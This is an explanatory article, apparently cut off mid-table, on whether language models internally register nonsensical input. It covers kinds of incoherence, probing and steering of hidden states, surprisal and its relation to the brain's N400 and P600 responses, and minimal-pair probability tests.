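# Whether language models internally register that an input makes no sense

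## Kinds of incoherence and how a model's internal states are read

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. It writes by choosing a word, appending it and repeating the computation. Nothing in this procedure requires the text to make sense. Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, a series of absurd questions. When asked "How many bonks are in a quoit?", GPT-3 replied that there are three. According to *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then placed a short preamble before the questions, instructing the model to answer nonsense with "yo be real". With the preamble, GPT-3 assigned "yo" a probability of 35.91% as the first word of its reply to the same question. The next most probable word, at 17.50%, was "A", the start of "A quoit has two bonks."

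A model can go along with a nonsensical question or treat it as faulty (pushback, for short). When it goes along, the transcript alone does not show what happened inside the network. GPT-3's replies with the preamble show that it could tell sense from nonsense under some conditions, but not that it did so when it answered the question about bonks. To find out, researchers examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, which requires a copy of the model. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers set during training), at sizes up to about 70 billion parameters. Applying this evidence to the largest commercial models is extrapolation.

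### Kinds of fault

"Nonsense" covers faults that have little in common. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses short event descriptions that begin the same way and differ only in their endings. Baking a cake inside an oven is probable. Baking it inside an airfryer is improbable because few people do it, but it is physically possible. Baking it inside a freezer is impossible because of thermodynamics. "Baking a cake inside a sigh" doesn't describe an event that could be assessed, and Hu and colleagues call it inconceivable. Two such descriptions that differ only in the feature under test form a minimal pair.

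In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish impossible events, which could happen in a world with different laws of nature, from inconceivable ones, which could not happen in any possible world. Their inconceivable sentences break a selectional restriction, a requirement that a verb places on its arguments. For example, "buy" requires an animate buyer, so "The laptop bought the teacher" breaks this restriction even though every word in it is ordinary.

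A false statement such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" describes a situation that is easy to conceive but not real. A contradiction cannot be true, but each of its parts can be true on its own. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gives the example of an object that is red all over and not red at the same time and in the same sense.

A text can be incoherent as a whole even if each of its sentences makes sense. The title of *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) gives the standard example, in which one sentence describes Mary as a vegetarian and a later one describes her eating a cheeseburger. A question can also be faulty, even though it asserts nothing. "When did Napoleon land on the Moon?" rests on the false premise that he landed there. This differs from a question with true premises that nobody can answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on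 the day she met Julius Caesar.

Plausible-sounding jargon is probably the hardest kind of incoherence to spot. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, presents a test of it called BullshitBench. Peter Gostev assembled the test's 100 questions, which put real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics into legitimate-looking structures. A question in that style might combine terms that are meaningful in some profession into a meaningless whole: "How far should we raise the elasticity of our audit trail to keep its half-life above the covenant threshold?"

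These kinds of incoherence are worth distinguishing because they call for different replies. "Can a human swallow an elephant whole?" asks about something impossible, but it is a sensible question, and GPT-3 correctly answered "no". Pushing back on the question would be a mistake. Recognizing each kind also takes different information, which may be the meaning of one verb, the laws of physics, a fact about Napoleon, or a sentence several lines back.

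People also distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, and not simply by how likely each event seems. Hu and colleagues asked 149 participants to sort event descriptions into probable, improbable, impossible and nonsense. The participants classified 83% of the inconceivable descriptions as nonsense and 63% of the impossible ones as impossible. Another 50 participants rated how likely each event was from 0 to 100. The impossible events averaged 5.0 and the inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

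### Unexpected and incoherent

Fiction makes it hard to treat all these faults as degrees of unexpectedness, even though a language model already computes how expected each word is. Hu and colleagues point out that after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing" the word "dragon" may be extremely likely, although dragons don't exist.

In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) tested how stories affect the predictions of ten open models with between 117 million and 30 billion parameters. In one of their 60 stories, a diamond talks to a girl, eats erasers and likes to sing, and the last part describes the diamond as either "foolish" or "valuable". Out of context, "valuable" is the more expected word, but after the story every model, on average, gave "foolish" a higher probability. *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (2023),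 however, reports a similar experiment with Dutch stories in which only two of six models gave a higher probability to a peanut being in love than to its being salted.

Metaphor causes the same difficulty on a larger scale, because it affects the test material itself. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, separate sentences that are odd but open to interpretation ("The building bounced through the party", said of a costume party) from pure nonsense ("settling dog transparent"). They took 200 sentences from five collections of deliberately deviant sentences and asked crowd workers to rate each from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first alone and then after a few lines of context written by a small language model. The average rose from 3.87 to 5.33 with contexts from Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini, and from 3.85 to 5.38 with contexts from Meta's Llama 3.1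 8B. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 once the context described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to move. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so the score of any one sentence is unreliable, but noise is unlikely to explain a rise of about one and a half points in the average. Many of the sentences that a model is marked wrong for accepting may therefore not deserve an objection.

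Jokes depend on being unexpected but still making sense. The second half of "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" is surprising, but it makes sense on a second look. Nonsense can also look normal, which makes it hard to detect by its rarity. Even with a preamble that taught it to reject nonsense, GPT-3 gave a formula when asked how to calculate the volume of a square. People mistakenly ask for the volume of a square often enough that the question looks normal.

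### From tokens to hidden states to probabilities

The models in question are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation in detail; what matters here is its outline. A program first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding, and every layer then adds something to that list. Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the list that belongs to token $t$ after layer $\ell$. This is the token's hidden state at that layer, and it obeys

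$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + f_t^{\ell}.$$

The term $a_t^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which takes a weighted sum of information from the current token and the tokens before it. The term $f_t^{\ell}$ comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Because each layer adds to the running total instead of replacing it, information from early layers can persist to the end. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the running total as a shared memory that the layers read from and write to. Gemma 3 4B, the open Google model that Lee studied, has 34 layers and each hidden state holds 2,560 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 870,400 numbers.

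Each token in a language model can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden states for "chilling", "drink" and "using" are therefore identical at every layer in "chilling a drink using ice" and "chilling a drink using yesterday", and any trace of the clash must appear at "yesterday" or later. For this reason, researchers usually read the hidden state of the offending word or of the last token. Lepori and colleagues read it at the final full stop. Hu and colleagues also ended each description with a full stop before scoring it, because "washing your hair with applause" could otherwise continue with "playing on a speaker in the bathroom" and make sense.

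After the last layer $L$, the model converts the hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the compact form that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives, the probabilities are

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{L})\big),$$

where LN rescales the hidden state and the matrix $W_U$ produces the logits. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

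### Surprisal

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in its context:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. After Cammarata's preamble, GPT-3 assigned "yo" a surprisal of 1.48 bits and "A" a surprisal of 2.51 bits. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers can either add or average the tokens' surprisals. Hu and colleagues average them so that longer words do not get higher surprisals merely because they are long.

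Surprisal takes little compute, needs no labelled examples, and predicts the N400, a negative shift in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a word that fits its context poorly. But it is an imprecise test for nonsense, because a high value may instead reflect fresh writing or a rare word. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between surprisal and how novel people find a metaphor. Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, compared eight sizes and 154 training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and found that word frequency predicted the novelty ratings better than surprisal did.

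The model computes the probability of "yesterday" from the hidden state of "using", before it has processed "yesterday". Surprisal therefore measures how unexpected the word was given the preceding words. The model computes the hidden state of "yesterday" with the word as input, so that state could in principle mark a fault that surprisal does not reflect, or the reverse.

### Tools for reading hidden states

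The commonest tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. *In Machina N400* (2025) poses the question in its barest form: can a linear decoder tell "anomaly or not" at a given layer better than chance? For a hidden state $h$ the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

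where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labelled examples and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that the input has the property.

Lee's experiment shows the precautions such a result needs. It used 85 statements in 17 families, each made up of a contradiction, paradox or conceptual puzzle, three rewordings of it and one coherent counterpart. Lee never split a family between training and testing, so the probe could not succeed by recognising a reworded sentence. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.79, against 0.5 for guessing. Classifiers given only the statements' length or wording scored 0.54 or lower. Lee acknowledges that every coherent statement was also a control, so the probe may have picked up some other trait of controls. Researchers also dispute how much any probe result reveals about what a model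 knows.

The difference-of-means direction dispenses with training. Lepori and colleagues feed the model many minimal pairs, record one hidden state for each sentence, and subtract the average for one class from the average for the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^{-}).$$

To classify a new pair, they take the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with $v$ and assign the sentence with the larger result to the first class. Because $v$ is computed only from averages, it is less able than a trained probe to fit accidental patterns in the data. But picking the worse of two sentences is easier than judging whether a single sentence is bad, and users' questions come without a second sentence for comparison.

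For single inputs, many studies report the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three faulty inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The faulty input scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89.

An AUROC pooled over different kinds of incoherence can hide a probe's failure on one of them. If half the faulty inputs are scrambled sentences that a probe ranks perfectly, and half are false premises on which it performs at chance, the pooled AUROC is 0.75. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe whose advantage over the model's own probabilities depended on the kind of fault. Trained on sentences with randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled tokens, it was better than those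 probabilities at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) contrasts them with probing, where the researcher chooses the property in advance. A network can represent more features than a hidden state has numbers by overlapping them, so a single number may respond to several unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the hidden state as a much longer list, with a training penalty that keeps most entries at zero. Lee used a sparse autoencoder that turned 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 11 were active on an average prompt. One feature was active on 9% of the paradoxes and on none of the other statements. This result is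 suggestive, but Lee chose the feature and measured it on the same 85 statements.

Steering changes a model's hidden states instead of only reading them. The researcher replaces a hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $v$ is the added direction and $\alpha$ sets its strength, and looks for a change in the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as one of the most direct tests of whether a feature influences behaviour or only accompanies it.

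### Decoded, used, reported

If a probe separates questions like the one about bonks from ordinary questions almost without error, the anomaly can be decoded from the hidden states. This depends only on the hidden states and the probe, so it would hold even if no later layer used the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists among the limits of probing that it carries no causal guarantee and may not reflect what the model actually does.

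Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing its internal states. If adding the direction on an ordinary question makes the model object, and subtracting it on a nonsensical one stops the objections, the later layers respond to it. A large enough push in any direction will disturb the output, so researchers also need to check that a random direction of the same length has less effect. Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that their directions can steer what models write. A positive result shows that the model can respond to the signal when someone supplies it, which is somewhat weaker than showing that it relies on the signal in normal operation. The signal may also affect the model without changing the wording of its reply, for instance by making it less confident in an answer that it gives anyway.

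The last question is whether the model reports the fault. BullshitBench grades replies as clear pushback, partial recognition (the reply flags a problem but engages with the premise) or accepted nonsense. The presence or absence of a report does not show whether the model registered the fault. For example, GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to "How does a computer hard drive work?" after a preamble of worked examples in which both questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. When the preamble also included two sensible "How" questions, GPT-3 answered normally, which suggests that the earlier objection came from the word "How" and had little to do with whether the question made sense.

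## The brain's N400 response and what surprisal predicts of it

Long before language models existed, researchers who study reading could separate registering a fault in a text from reporting it, because they could record the brain's electrical activity while people read. The response to a single word is hard to make out in the voltage measured at the scalp, so researchers align the recordings at the moment each word appears and average them over many words and readers. The resulting curve is called an event-related potential. Like a difference-of-means direction, it describes a class of inputs and is a poor guide to any one sentence.

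### The discovery of the N400

Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, had people read 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. A random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that fitted the grammar but not the meaning. The mismatch was moderate in the first experiment ("He took a sip from the waterfall") and strong in the second, which had new participants ("He took a sip from the transmitter"). On a scale from 1 (expected) to 7 (totally unexpected), people rated the normal endings 1.39 on average, the moderate mismatches 6.28 and the strong ones 6.96.

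Earlier work suggested that the senseless endings would produce the P300, a positive wave that typically follows many kinds of surprising stimuli. They instead produced the N400, a negative wave that began about 250 milliseconds after the word and peaked at about 400. It was larger for "transmitter" endings than for "waterfall" endings, and all 12 participants in the second experiment showed it. In a third experiment every sentence ended sensibly, but a quarter of the final words appeared in larger letters. Those words produced a late positive wave, so the N400 was not a response to just any surprise. Kutas and Hillyard suggested that it reflected an interruption of normal reading and a "second look" at the offending word, though they were not yet certain. Three years later Kutas and Hillyard (1983), in *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies*, put semantic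 anomalies and grammatical errors in prose passages. The anomalies produced a large N400, and the errors produced smaller and less consistent responses.

### What changes the size of the N400

Every word elicits an N400, whether or not it makes sense, but the size of the response varies. *Category Mistakes Electrified* therefore distinguishes the N400 itself from the N400 effect, which is the difference in size between the responses to a target word and a control word.

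The best-known influence on the N400's size is how expected the word is. Psychologists measure this as cloze probability, the share of people who complete a sentence with a given word. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) had at least 35 students complete each sentence, such as "It's hard to admit when one is ...", which most often ended with "wrong". The most popular endings had an average cloze probability of 49.8%. The higher a word's cloze probability, the smaller its N400, and some studies have found a correlation of −0.9 or stronger between the two.

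The size of the N400 depends on how well the context supports the word that appears. "The bill was due at the end of the hour" violates a strong expectation of "month". "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key" violates no particular expectation, since he could have forgotten anything. Yet the two endings elicit N400s of similar size. Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, take this to mean that a supportive context shrinks the N400, but a violated prediction does not enlarge it. If the N400 were an error signal, it would be expected to grow when a prediction is violated, not to shrink when the context is supportive.

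The N400 to an unexpected word is also smaller when that word is related to the expected one. Kutas and Hillyard (1984) first reported this in *Brain potentials during reading reflect word expectancy and semantic association*. After "He liked lemon and sugar in his", where readers expect "tea", "coffee" elicited a smaller N400 than "dog". The same happens when both endings are nonsense. "Meg will go to the park to walk her tail tomorrow" elicits a smaller N400 than the same sentence with "tyre", because "tail" is related to the expected word "dog". The N400 also varies between sentences that make equally good sense. It is smaller for the typical "prosecutors accuse defendants" than for the atypical "prosecutors accuse sheriffs".

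Early experiments on negation showed how little the N400 can depend on what a sentence as a whole asserts. As Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues recount, Ira Fischler and colleagues found in the 1980s that "a robin is a bird" and "a robin is not a bird" elicited equivalent N400s. Both were smaller than the N400s for "a robin is a vehicle" and "a robin is not a vehicle". The true statement that a robin is not a vehicle therefore elicited a larger N400 than the false statement that a robin is not a bird. Later work found some sensitivity to words like "often" and "rarely", with "crops" eliciting a slightly smaller N400 in "farmers often grow crops" than in "farmers rarely grow crops".

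The N400 can also stay the same when a sentence gets who does what to whom wrong. A murder cannot witness anything, but in an experiment by Albert Kim and Lee Osterhout, "The murder had been witnessing" did not elicit a reliably larger N400 than ordinary control sentences. "The unpleasant cough syrup was witnessing", in which the words are unrelated, elicited a reliably larger one. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, describe a similar case from a German study. "John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu" is odd, but "menu" elicits no larger an N400 than when John has just entered the restaurant.

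The P600, a positive wave about 600 milliseconds after the word, does appear in these cases. Researchers had associated it mainly with grammatical errors, but it also follows words that are unexpected because of their meaning or the situation, and it is no smaller when the word is related to the context. *A Tale of Two Positivities and the N400* (Kuperberg, Brothers and Wlotko, 2020) used three-sentence stories that led readers to expect a certain kind of event, such as lifeguards cautioning someone. An object that could not be cautioned, such as a drawer, elicited a late positive wave towards the back of the head. A sensible but unexpected person elicited a different positive wave, towards the front, if the story had strongly suggested someone else. The later waves therefore come closer than the N400 to separating nonsense from mere surprise. However, the P600 is not specific to nonsense,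 since a grammatical error in an intelligible sentence also elicits it.

### Three accounts of the N400

Some theories treat the N400 as a consequence of prediction. The reader's brain activates features of likely words before they appear, and the N400 reflects how much of the actual word it had not activated. Michaelov and Bergen call this a kind of prediction error, but one that counts only the word that appears, not the alternatives that did not. The account explains "coffee" well, because predicting "tea" activates many of the features the two drinks share. It explains the menu less well, because the menu ought to be unexpected once John has left the restaurant.

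In a second account, the N400 measures the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from long-term memory, and anything related in the context can make retrieval easier. Harm Brouwer and colleagues adopted this idea in their Retrieval-Integration theory, which attributes the P600 to the work of fitting the retrieved meaning into an interpretation of the sentence. "Menu" produces a small N400 because the restaurant makes it easy to retrieve, and a P600 because it is hard to integrate once John has left. A version of this account that relied on association alone could not explain results from Seana Coulson and colleagues. They found that "aluminum" elicits a much smaller N400 after "tin" when the two words appear as a pair. When someone "put a tin can right down the garbage aluminum", the earlier "tin" reduced the N400 far less, and the word's fit with the whole sentence had a much larger effect.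 Retrieval-Integration theory avoids this problem because it allows expectation to ease retrieval as well.

Milena Rabovsky and colleagues proposed that the N400 reflects how much a word changes the reader's representation of the event the sentence describes. A word that adds little new information changes the representation little, even if it is in the wrong role, so the account can explain why reversed roles produce a small N400. This account also translates most directly into hidden states, because it concerns a change in an internal state and not only a probability. Alma Lindborg and Rabovsky tested it on a large language model in 2021 and found that the change in the model's internal activations partially reflected the N400.

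The accounts differ on where, if anywhere, the brain checks whether a sentence makes sense. None links that check to the N400. In Retrieval-Integration theory, the P600 reflects the process closest to it.

### How well surprisal predicts the N400

Surprisal is an obvious candidate for predicting the N400 because it also depends only on the probability of the word that appears. In *Word surprisal predicts N400 amplitude during reading* (2013), Frank, Otten and colleagues calculated the surprisal of every word in 205 sentences with three types of language model, including Markov models, which predict a word from the few words before it. Their longer report, *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words* (2015), compared several measures of information with several brain responses to naturally occurring sentences. Surprisal significantly predicted the N400, and was a better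 predictor than measures that take the model's other candidate words into account, but it did not predict the P600.

In ordinary text, expected words are usually also related to their context, so a correlation leaves open which of the two it reflects. Michaelov and Bergen therefore gave two recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model than the transformer, the sentences from eleven published N400 experiments. For each contrast they asked whether surprisal differed wherever the N400 had differed. Some of the results were these:

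| Contrast | N400 in readers | Surprisal in both models |
|---|---|---|
| The boat sailed down the river and *sank* / *coughed* | larger for "coughed" | higher for "coughed" |
| Prosecutors accuse *defendants* / *sheriffs* | larger for "sheriffs" | higher for "sheriffs" |
| going to the library to borrow a *page* / *sofa* | larger for "sofa" | higher for "sofa" |
| *Most* / *few* prosecutors accuse defendants | larger for "defendants" after "few" | no significant difference |
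| The aunt heard that *she* / *he* | no significant difference | higher for "he" |
| The murder had been *witnessed* / *witnessing* | no significant difference | higher for "witnessing" |

The mismatches go in both directions. Surprisal did not reflect what "few" does to the meaning of a sentence, but it rose for the example in which a murder does the witnessing, where the N400 did not. That rise is a failure for modeling the brain but the right result for detecting faulty input.

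Larger models have improved the fit between surprisal and the N400. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues recorded the N400s of 50 people who read sentences with four kinds of ending. "On his vacation, he got some much needed ..." could end in "rest" (the most popular completion), "relaxation" (related to "rest"), "sun" (unrelated but plausible) or "airlines" (implausible). They took surprisal from the largest original version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Surprisal requires only a model's output probabilities, so they could use a model larger than the usual open-weight ones.

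GPT-3's surprisal predicted the N400 better than cloze probability, plausibility ratings, or two measures of how similar the final word was to the rest of the sentence. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how much a predictor improves the fit over a baseline, was 126.6 for surprisal, 114.5 for plausibility and 31.6 for cloze probability. Adding plausibility to an analysis that already included surprisal did not significantly improve the fit. Cloze probability predicts the N400 less well partly because it is zero both for "airlines" and for many sensible but rare words, whereas a language model gives each of them a distinct probability.

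Surprisal correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings of how implausible the sentences were, which suggests that much of the information needed to reject "airlines" as nonsense is present in the output probabilities. But the test sentences were short, and their faults were in the last word. GPT-3's surprisal also did not fully reflect one feature of the N400. "Relaxation" and the other related endings elicited almost the same response as the most popular endings, although their average cloze probability was only 2.3%.

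### Nonsense that stays on topic

Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, tested whether language models also favour anomalous words that are related to the context. They used sentences from three N400 experiments, each with a related and an unrelated ending. Neither ending made sense, and no participant had offered either as a completion. In one, a mountain biker hits a tree, and it is a good thing he was wearing his "helmet", "dirt" or "table". In another, a commuter drives to work in her "car", "brakes" or "poetry". People show a smaller N400 to "dirt" than to "table", and to "brakes" than to "poetry".

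All eight transformer models, including GPT-2, GPT-J and two multilingual models, followed the human pattern by giving lower surprisal to the related nonsense, except that BERT, the least powerful of them, showed no difference on sentences like the commuter example. In their 2022 paper, Michaelov and Bergen conclude that prediction alone is enough to produce the effect, so there is no need to assume a separate associative mechanism in the brain, though they note that a computer model cannot prove that the brain works this way.

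The result shows that surprisal can miss incoherence. Nonsense made of related words gets lower surprisal than nonsense made of unrelated words, although it is no more meaningful. The questions in BullshitBench are of the first kind. A surprisal threshold that caught "wearing his table" might well miss "wearing his dirt", and it would probably do worse on a question about the half-life of an audit trail.

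### What surprisal misses

Krieger and colleagues aimed to separate relatedness completely from expectedness. They used three German experiments in which the N400 and the P600 follow different patterns, so no single number per word could reproduce both. They calculated surprisal with three open models: two versions of GerPT-2, with 176 million and 876 million parameters, and LeoLM, with 13 billion.

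The first experiment varied the verb and an intervening clause. A person either "sharpened" or "ate" an axe ("ate" breaks a selectional restriction) before he either stacked wood or watched a film. Both the verb and the clause affected the N400, but only the verb affected the P600. Surprisal from the two larger models reproduced the N400 pattern reasonably well, but only because it was also sensitive to the related words in the clause about wood. This sensitivity also led it to predict a small P600 difference that the readers did not show.

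The second experiment used three versions of the example with John and the menu, in which he entered a restaurant, left a restaurant or entered an apartment. Only the apartment version elicited a larger N400 to "menu". Both odd versions elicited a larger P600, although in the apartment version this became visible only after a statistical correction, because the strong N400 was still lowering the voltage when the P600 began. The 13-billion-parameter model gave "menu" noticeably higher surprisal after John had left the restaurant than after he had entered it. This correctly reflects the lower plausibility but wrongly predicts a larger N400. The smallest model gave "menu" about the same surprisal in both cases, which matches the N400 because the model did not reflect the oddity. None of the three models adequately reproduced the corrected P600.

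In the third experiment, a story mentioned a tourist several times, and then someone "dismissed", "weighed" or "signed" the tourist. The repetition removed any N400 difference, while the P600 grew as the verb became less plausible. The models' surprisal was higher for "weighed" and "signed" than for "dismissed", but it did not reliably separate the merely odd "weighed" from the absurd "signed". Krieger and colleagues argue from the three experiments that the P600 tracks the true improbability of a word better than the N400 does, and that better models will probably come closer to the P600. Three models and one language are a narrow basis for that forecast, and the largest model tested is small by 2026 standards.

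If a model's surprisal matched the N400 perfectly, it would not reflect the fault in John's visit to the menu, so a good fit to the N400 is not evidence that a model's probabilities distinguish sense from nonsense. Which models fit human data best depends on what researchers measure. Larger and better-trained models tend to fit the N400 better, while *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds the opposite for reading times, where the best predictors are models that resemble simple counts of short word sequences.

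Swapped roles remain a hard case for surprisal. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) measures it for each minimal pair as

$$S(\text{verb} \mid \text{implausible context}) - S(\text{verb} \mid \text{plausible context}),$$

so that a positive value means the model found the verb more surprising where the roles made it implausible. Language models could tell the plausible contexts from the implausible ones, but none showed the same selective pattern as human readers, whose sensitivity depends on the kind of role error.

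*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) explains the relation between the two waves by splitting a word's surprisal into two parts:

$$S = A + B.$$

Here $A$ is the surprisal given a shallow representation of the input, which may miss an error, and $B$ is the additional surprisal given what the text actually contains. The theory is that $A$ determines the N400 and $B$ the P600. For "the murder that witnesses", a shallow reading in which people witness a murder keeps $A$ low, while the grammar of the actual sentence makes $B$ high. With probabilities from GPT-2, $A$ predicted the N400 in all three data sets tested. $B$ predicted the P600 in two of them, though only weakly in one, and failed for sentences with swapped roles. The paper's explanation is that GPT-2's probabilities barely changed when the roles were swapped. If so, the theory may be sound, but it can't predict the P600 for an error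 that the model's probabilities don't reflect.

All these studies compute surprisal from the model's final output. Krieger and colleagues suggest that earlier layers might correspond better to the N400 and later layers to the P600. Testing this would require looking inside the model, as *In Machina N400* does for anomalies in general.

### Registering without reporting in people

The clearest evidence that a brain can process a word's meaning without the person being able to report the word comes from the attentional blink. When people watch a rapid stream of items and detect one target, they tend to miss further targets for about half a second. Luck, Vogel and Shapiro (1996), in *Word meanings can be accessed but not reported during the attentional blink*, presented words during this period and found from the N400 that people extracted the words' meanings, even though they often could not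 report them. In a later experiment by Vogel and colleagues, described in Open University course material, a context word such as "shoe" appeared for a second before the stream, and the second target could be a related word such as "foot". If the N400 depends on whether the target is related to "shoe", the brain has processed the target's meaning, even if the person cannot report the word.

*Electrophysiological Evidence for Both Perceptual and Postperceptual Selection during the Attentional Blink* varied how demanding the first target was to perceive. The N400 to the second target survived the blink when the first was easy, but disappeared completely when it was demanding. A person's failure to report a word therefore doesn't show, alone, whether the brain registered it. The brain also registered only a mismatch between two words in these experiments, which is very different from a fault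 in a sentence or a question.

The Moses illusion is closer to the behaviour of language models. Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although they know that Noah built the Ark. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described the illusion in 1981. It weakens when the substituted name has less in common with Noah. Moses fits the topic, as "dirt" does after the mountain biking accident.

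People who answer "two" may register the fault without mentioning it, as in the attentional blink, or their brains may never register it. In 2011, Anthony Sanford, Hartmut Leuthold and colleagues tested this by recording event-related potentials for anomalies that people often overlook, such as a court case in which the victim receives a ten-year sentence. Obvious anomalies produced the usual N400 effect, but the easily missed ones did not, even when participants noticed them. The noticed ones produced a late positive wave instead. When participants missed the anomaly, the recordings showed no clear sign that the brain had registered it.

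## Sentence probability as a test for nonsense

The N400 studies used surprisal to predict how a reader's brain responds to one word. Researchers can also add up the surprisals of a whole sentence and use the total to test the model itself. This is the simplest test of whether a model distinguishes sense from nonsense, because it needs only the output probabilities. A sentence's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words,

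$$\log_2 P(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

which is the total surprisal with a minus sign in front. In the usual version of the test, a researcher scores both members of a minimal pair and counts the model as correct if the sensible sentence scores higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

### A worked pair

Suppose a model gives the words of two sentences these log-probabilities, in bits (the numbers are invented for illustration):

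| Sentence | The | first noun | bought | the | second noun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | −4 | −10 | −9 | −2 | −8 | −33 |
| The laptop bought the teacher | −4 | −12 | −13 | −2 | −12 | −43 |

The sensible sentence scores 10 bits higher, so the model gives it about a thousand times the probability of the other and passes the test. Eight of the ten bits come from "bought" and the last noun, where the clash in meaning occurs. The other two arise only because fewer sentences begin with "The laptop" than with "The teacher".

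The comparison is informative because both sentences use the same five words. "The milliner bought the fedora" makes sense, but its nouns are rare. If "milliner" scores −20 and "fedora" −14, and the other words score as they did in the teacher sentence, the total is −49, which is worse than the total for "The laptop bought the teacher." Extra length has the same effect. "The teacher bought the laptop on Tuesday" falls to −45 if each added word lowers the total by 6 bits. Dividing by the number of words corrects for length, since the Tuesday sentence then averages −6.4 and "The laptop bought the teacher" averages −8.6. The milliner sentence still scores worse than both, with an average of −9.8.

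Real models produce such reversals too. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Their explanation is that people mostly write about a single moon. They break down the probability of a string of words $s$ as

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m),$$

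where $m$ is the message that the writer wants to convey and $g$ records whether the writer expresses it grammatically. Two strings that differ by one grammatical error convey nearly the same message, so $P(m)$ affects both equally and the remaining difference reflects the error. Strings from different pairs have different messages, and $P(m)$ can then swamp everything else. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese bore this out: probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical strings poorly when they did not come from the same pair.

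This justification applies only partly to nonsense. "The laptop bought the teacher" is grammatical and differs from its partner in meaning, so the test compares how probable two messages are, and a message can be improbable without being senseless. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Event knowledge in large language models* that how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens, because people tend to report what is worth reporting.

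### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf and colleagues ran the minimal-pair test on five open models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023). They also asked people to rate how plausible or typical each event was, and counted the raters as correct when the sensible sentence had the higher average rating.

| Example pair | Number of pairs | Accuracy of the five models | Accuracy of people |
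|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop / The laptop bought the teacher | 128 | 93–98% | 100% |
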